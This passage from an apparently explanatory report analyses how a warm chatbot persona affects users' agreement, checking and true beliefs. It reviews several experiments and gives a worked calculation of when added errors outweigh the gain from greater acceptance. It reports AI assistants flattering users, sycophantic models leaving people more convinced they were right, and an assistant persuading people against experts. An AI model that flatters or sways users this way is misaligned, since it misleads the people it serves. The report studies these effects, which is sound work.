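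The table shows the estimated effects of warmth in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 0.7 means the odds of the outcome roughly double.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
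| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | -0.29 | 0.30 | 0.347 |
| Chose the correct answer, all questions | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Opened a website other than an AI tool | -0.59 | 0.88 | 0.502 |

If a user has a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer, an effect of 0.72 means they have about a 67% chance of accepting the warm chatbot's wrong answer. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% (almost no effect) to 80% (a very large effect).

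Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was wrong (0.72) as when it was right (0.66). The researchers emphasize that only the first effect was statistically significant, and they suggest that warmth nudges people who are uncertain because their sources conflict. But one p-value is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and the other is just above it, which does not mean that the effects differ. A real difference would be alarming, because warmth would then make people believe mistakes without making them believe correct answers.

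The estimated effects of warmth on right and wrong answers differ by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.48 if the two estimates are independent. If the true effects were identical, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 90% of the time. The estimates are not fully independent, because the same people answered both kinds of question, but no plausible adjustment would make so small a difference significant.

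A better reading is that warmth may have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whatever it told them. This is also uncertain, because the effect on agreement across all questions was not significant. If the effect is real, it is a form of overtrust, because people agreed with the chatbot more without becoming better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Extra agreement of this kind would barely change overall accuracy in an experiment where the chatbot is right exactly half the time, because the additional correct answers people accept would roughly offset the additional mistakes. Rejecting a mistake also didn't guarantee a correct answer, since two of the three remaining options were wrong too. So it is unsurprising that warmth had no detectable effect on accuracy. The same persona could have a different effect with a chatbot that is usually right.

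Warmth also did not detectably change how often people checked answers. But people's habits varied so much that the experiment could have missed a large effect. For example, 82 participants opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. If warmth made people agree more, it would have the same effect.

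Few people seemed to notice the tone. Only seven mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor." If warmth affects most users without their noticing, asking them whether it sways them won't reveal much.

### Praise and emojis in an argument against experts

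*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same researchers, found a different pattern when a chatbot had to argue for a position. The researchers asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that was planning flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered the same questions again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

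The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's questions and added emojis. In the tailored versions, it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Of those who first approved the budget, share who then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
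| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth without tailoring made the fall in confidence 7.7 points smaller, after adjusting for differences between the groups (p = 0.022). In the tailored versions, warmth made the fall 4.0 points larger, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Warmth had no detectable effect on average across the tailored and untailored versions, so the result does not show that friendly assistants are generally less persuasive.

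It is unclear why praise and emojis would weaken an argument. The researchers suggest that praise may look like a sales tactic and that emojis can make a writer seem less competent in a formal setting. Participants rated the plain, neutral assistant highest for honesty and lack of bias (5.09 out of 7, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), but the differences were not statistically significant. Warmth that responds to the person's situation, as in the sympathetic reply about the antidepressant, might have a different effect from praise such as "Great question."

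More than half of the participants who had approved the budget changed their minds, whichever of the four assistants they talked to. The experiment detected no difference in this share between versions, though it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between the warm and neutral ones. Participants may simply have found the arguments good. The budget was imaginary and there was no correct decision about it, so the experiment can measure how much people followed the assistant but not whether they trusted it too much.

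The two experiments need not contradict each other. A pleasant tone may sway someone who is guessing at a trivia question and has little else to go on, while someone reading three reasons to doubt an expert can judge the reasons themselves. A safety warning is usually more like an argument than a trivia answer. However, the assistant that gave those reasons was arguing that a danger was smaller than experts believed, which is the opposite of a warning, and participants' own homes were not at risk. The main effects of warmth alone had p-values of 0.030 and 0.022, so either result could also disappear in a larger study.

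### Liking an adviser, trusting it and finding out that it is wrong

People can feel comfortable relying on an adviser without thinking it honest or able. *Personalized to Persuade* measured that comfort, which it calls emotional trust, separately from competent trust, which covers honesty, integrity and lack of bias. Warmth had no detectable effect on either. With the other kind of trust held constant, each extra point of competent trust went with a further 3.5-point fall in confidence in the experts, and each extra point of emotional trust with 2.9 points less. Participants answered the trust questions after making their decision, so these links don't show that trust caused the change.

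The distinction applies to the financial advisers that Takayanagi and colleagues studied in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025). According to *The Decision to Verify*, people placed emotional trust in particular in the extroverted adviser, whose guidance was worse. Comfort with an adviser is a poor guide to the quality of its advice. That comfort may matter most when people choose whom to consult next, because they may return to the adviser they enjoyed more.

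*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026) found that participants similarly preferred a sycophantic model's advice about a personal conflict, even though discussing the conflict with it left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. These changes are stronger evidence of harm than a trust rating. But the model changed people's views by agreeing with them, so the study is evidence about sycophancy. A warm model that disagreed might have the opposite effect.

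Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from repeated conversations to discount a pleasant but unreliable chatbot. Participants had several conversations with an assistant that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate assistant far more than on the inaccurate one (67% against 21%). Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

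People generally trusted the assistant at first and became more skeptical only when they saw that it was wrong. Flattery was the assistants' strategy most strongly associated with success. This doesn't prove that flattery works, because assistants may have flattered people who were already inclined to agree. But it does suggest that a flattering tone doesn't stop people from believing an assistant that is wrong, even though praise seemed to be a disadvantage in the flood experiment.

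People often find out late, or never, that health advice was wrong. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that stopping an antidepressant is harmless, the user may feel dizzy three days later and blame a virus. The user then can't learn how far to trust the chatbot, so the developer has to make sure the warm version is accurate before releasing it.

### How many users end up with a true belief

A calculation can combine the effects of warmth on belief and on errors. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a chatbot a question with one true answer. Each user either believes the reply or keeps the belief they would have had without it. All the figures in the next table are assumptions.

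| Assumed input | Symbol | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are wrong | e | 12% | 12% or more |
| Share of users who accept a right reply | a | 70% | 80% |
| Share of users who accept a wrong reply | b | 50% | 60% |
| Share of users who would hold the true belief without the chatbot | q | 50% | 50% |

The 12% is roughly the original models' average error rate on plain questions in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The estimates from the trivia experiment imply that the odds of acceptance about double. The increases of ten percentage points used here are smaller than that, but well within the estimates' wide margins of error.

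The share of users who end up with a true belief is:

q + (1 − e) × a × (1 − q) − e × b × q

The middle term counts people who give up a false belief because of a correct reply, and the last term counts those who give up a true belief because of a wrong one.

With the neutral chatbot, 880 users get a right reply. Of these, 616 accept it and half of the other 264 hold the true belief anyway, so 748 end up with the true belief. Another 120 users get a wrong reply. Of these, 60 accept it and half of the other 60 hold the true belief, which brings the total with the true belief to 778.

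| Chatbot | Error rate | Users with a true belief, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.0% | 778 |
| Warm, no additional errors | 12.0% | 816 |
| Warm, at the turning point | 17.4% | 778 |
| Warm, 7.4 points more errors | 19.4% | 764 |
| Warm, 11.9 points more errors | 23.9% | 733 |

If warmth changes only how readily people believe the chatbot, 38 more users end up with a true belief. The benefit shrinks as the error rate rises and disappears at an increase of about 5.4 points. The last two rows use the increases that Ibrahim and colleagues measured for plain questions and for sad users. Both are larger than 5.4 points, so on these assumptions the warm model leaves its users less well informed than the neutral one.

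The increase in errors at which warmth starts to do harm depends on how much warmth increases acceptance. If acceptance rises by only five points, harm starts when errors have risen by 2.9 points. If the odds of accepting a reply double, whether the reply is right or wrong, harm starts at about 6.0 points, which is still below the measured increase of 7.4.

If warmth adds no errors and raises acceptance of right and wrong replies by the same number of percentage points, it helps users who, on their own, would be right less often than the chatbot and harms those who would be right more often. For example, greater acceptance of a chatbot that is right 88% of the time helps people who would otherwise be guessing, but slightly harms a group of pharmacists who would be right 90% of the time.

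When a user already holds a false belief, they have no true one to lose (q is 0), so the share who end up with the truth is the share who receive a correction and accept it. With the neutral chatbot this is 88% × 70%, or 616 out of 1,000. A warm chatbot with no additional errors would raise it to 704. The turning point is higher here, at 11 additional points of error.

That is also the increase Ibrahim and colleagues found when users stated a false belief, so on these assumptions warmth would gain nothing. In practice it would probably do worse, because even the original models made more mistakes with these users. If the neutral chatbot were wrong 30% of the time, the warm one's error rate could rise by only about nine percentage points before warmth did more harm than good.

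Warmth may also increase acceptance of corrections by less than ten points. When Costello and colleagues removed most of the rapport from their dialogues, people gave up their false beliefs about as readily as before. If warmth doesn't make people more likely to accept a correction, the turning point is zero, and any additional error means fewer users learn the truth.
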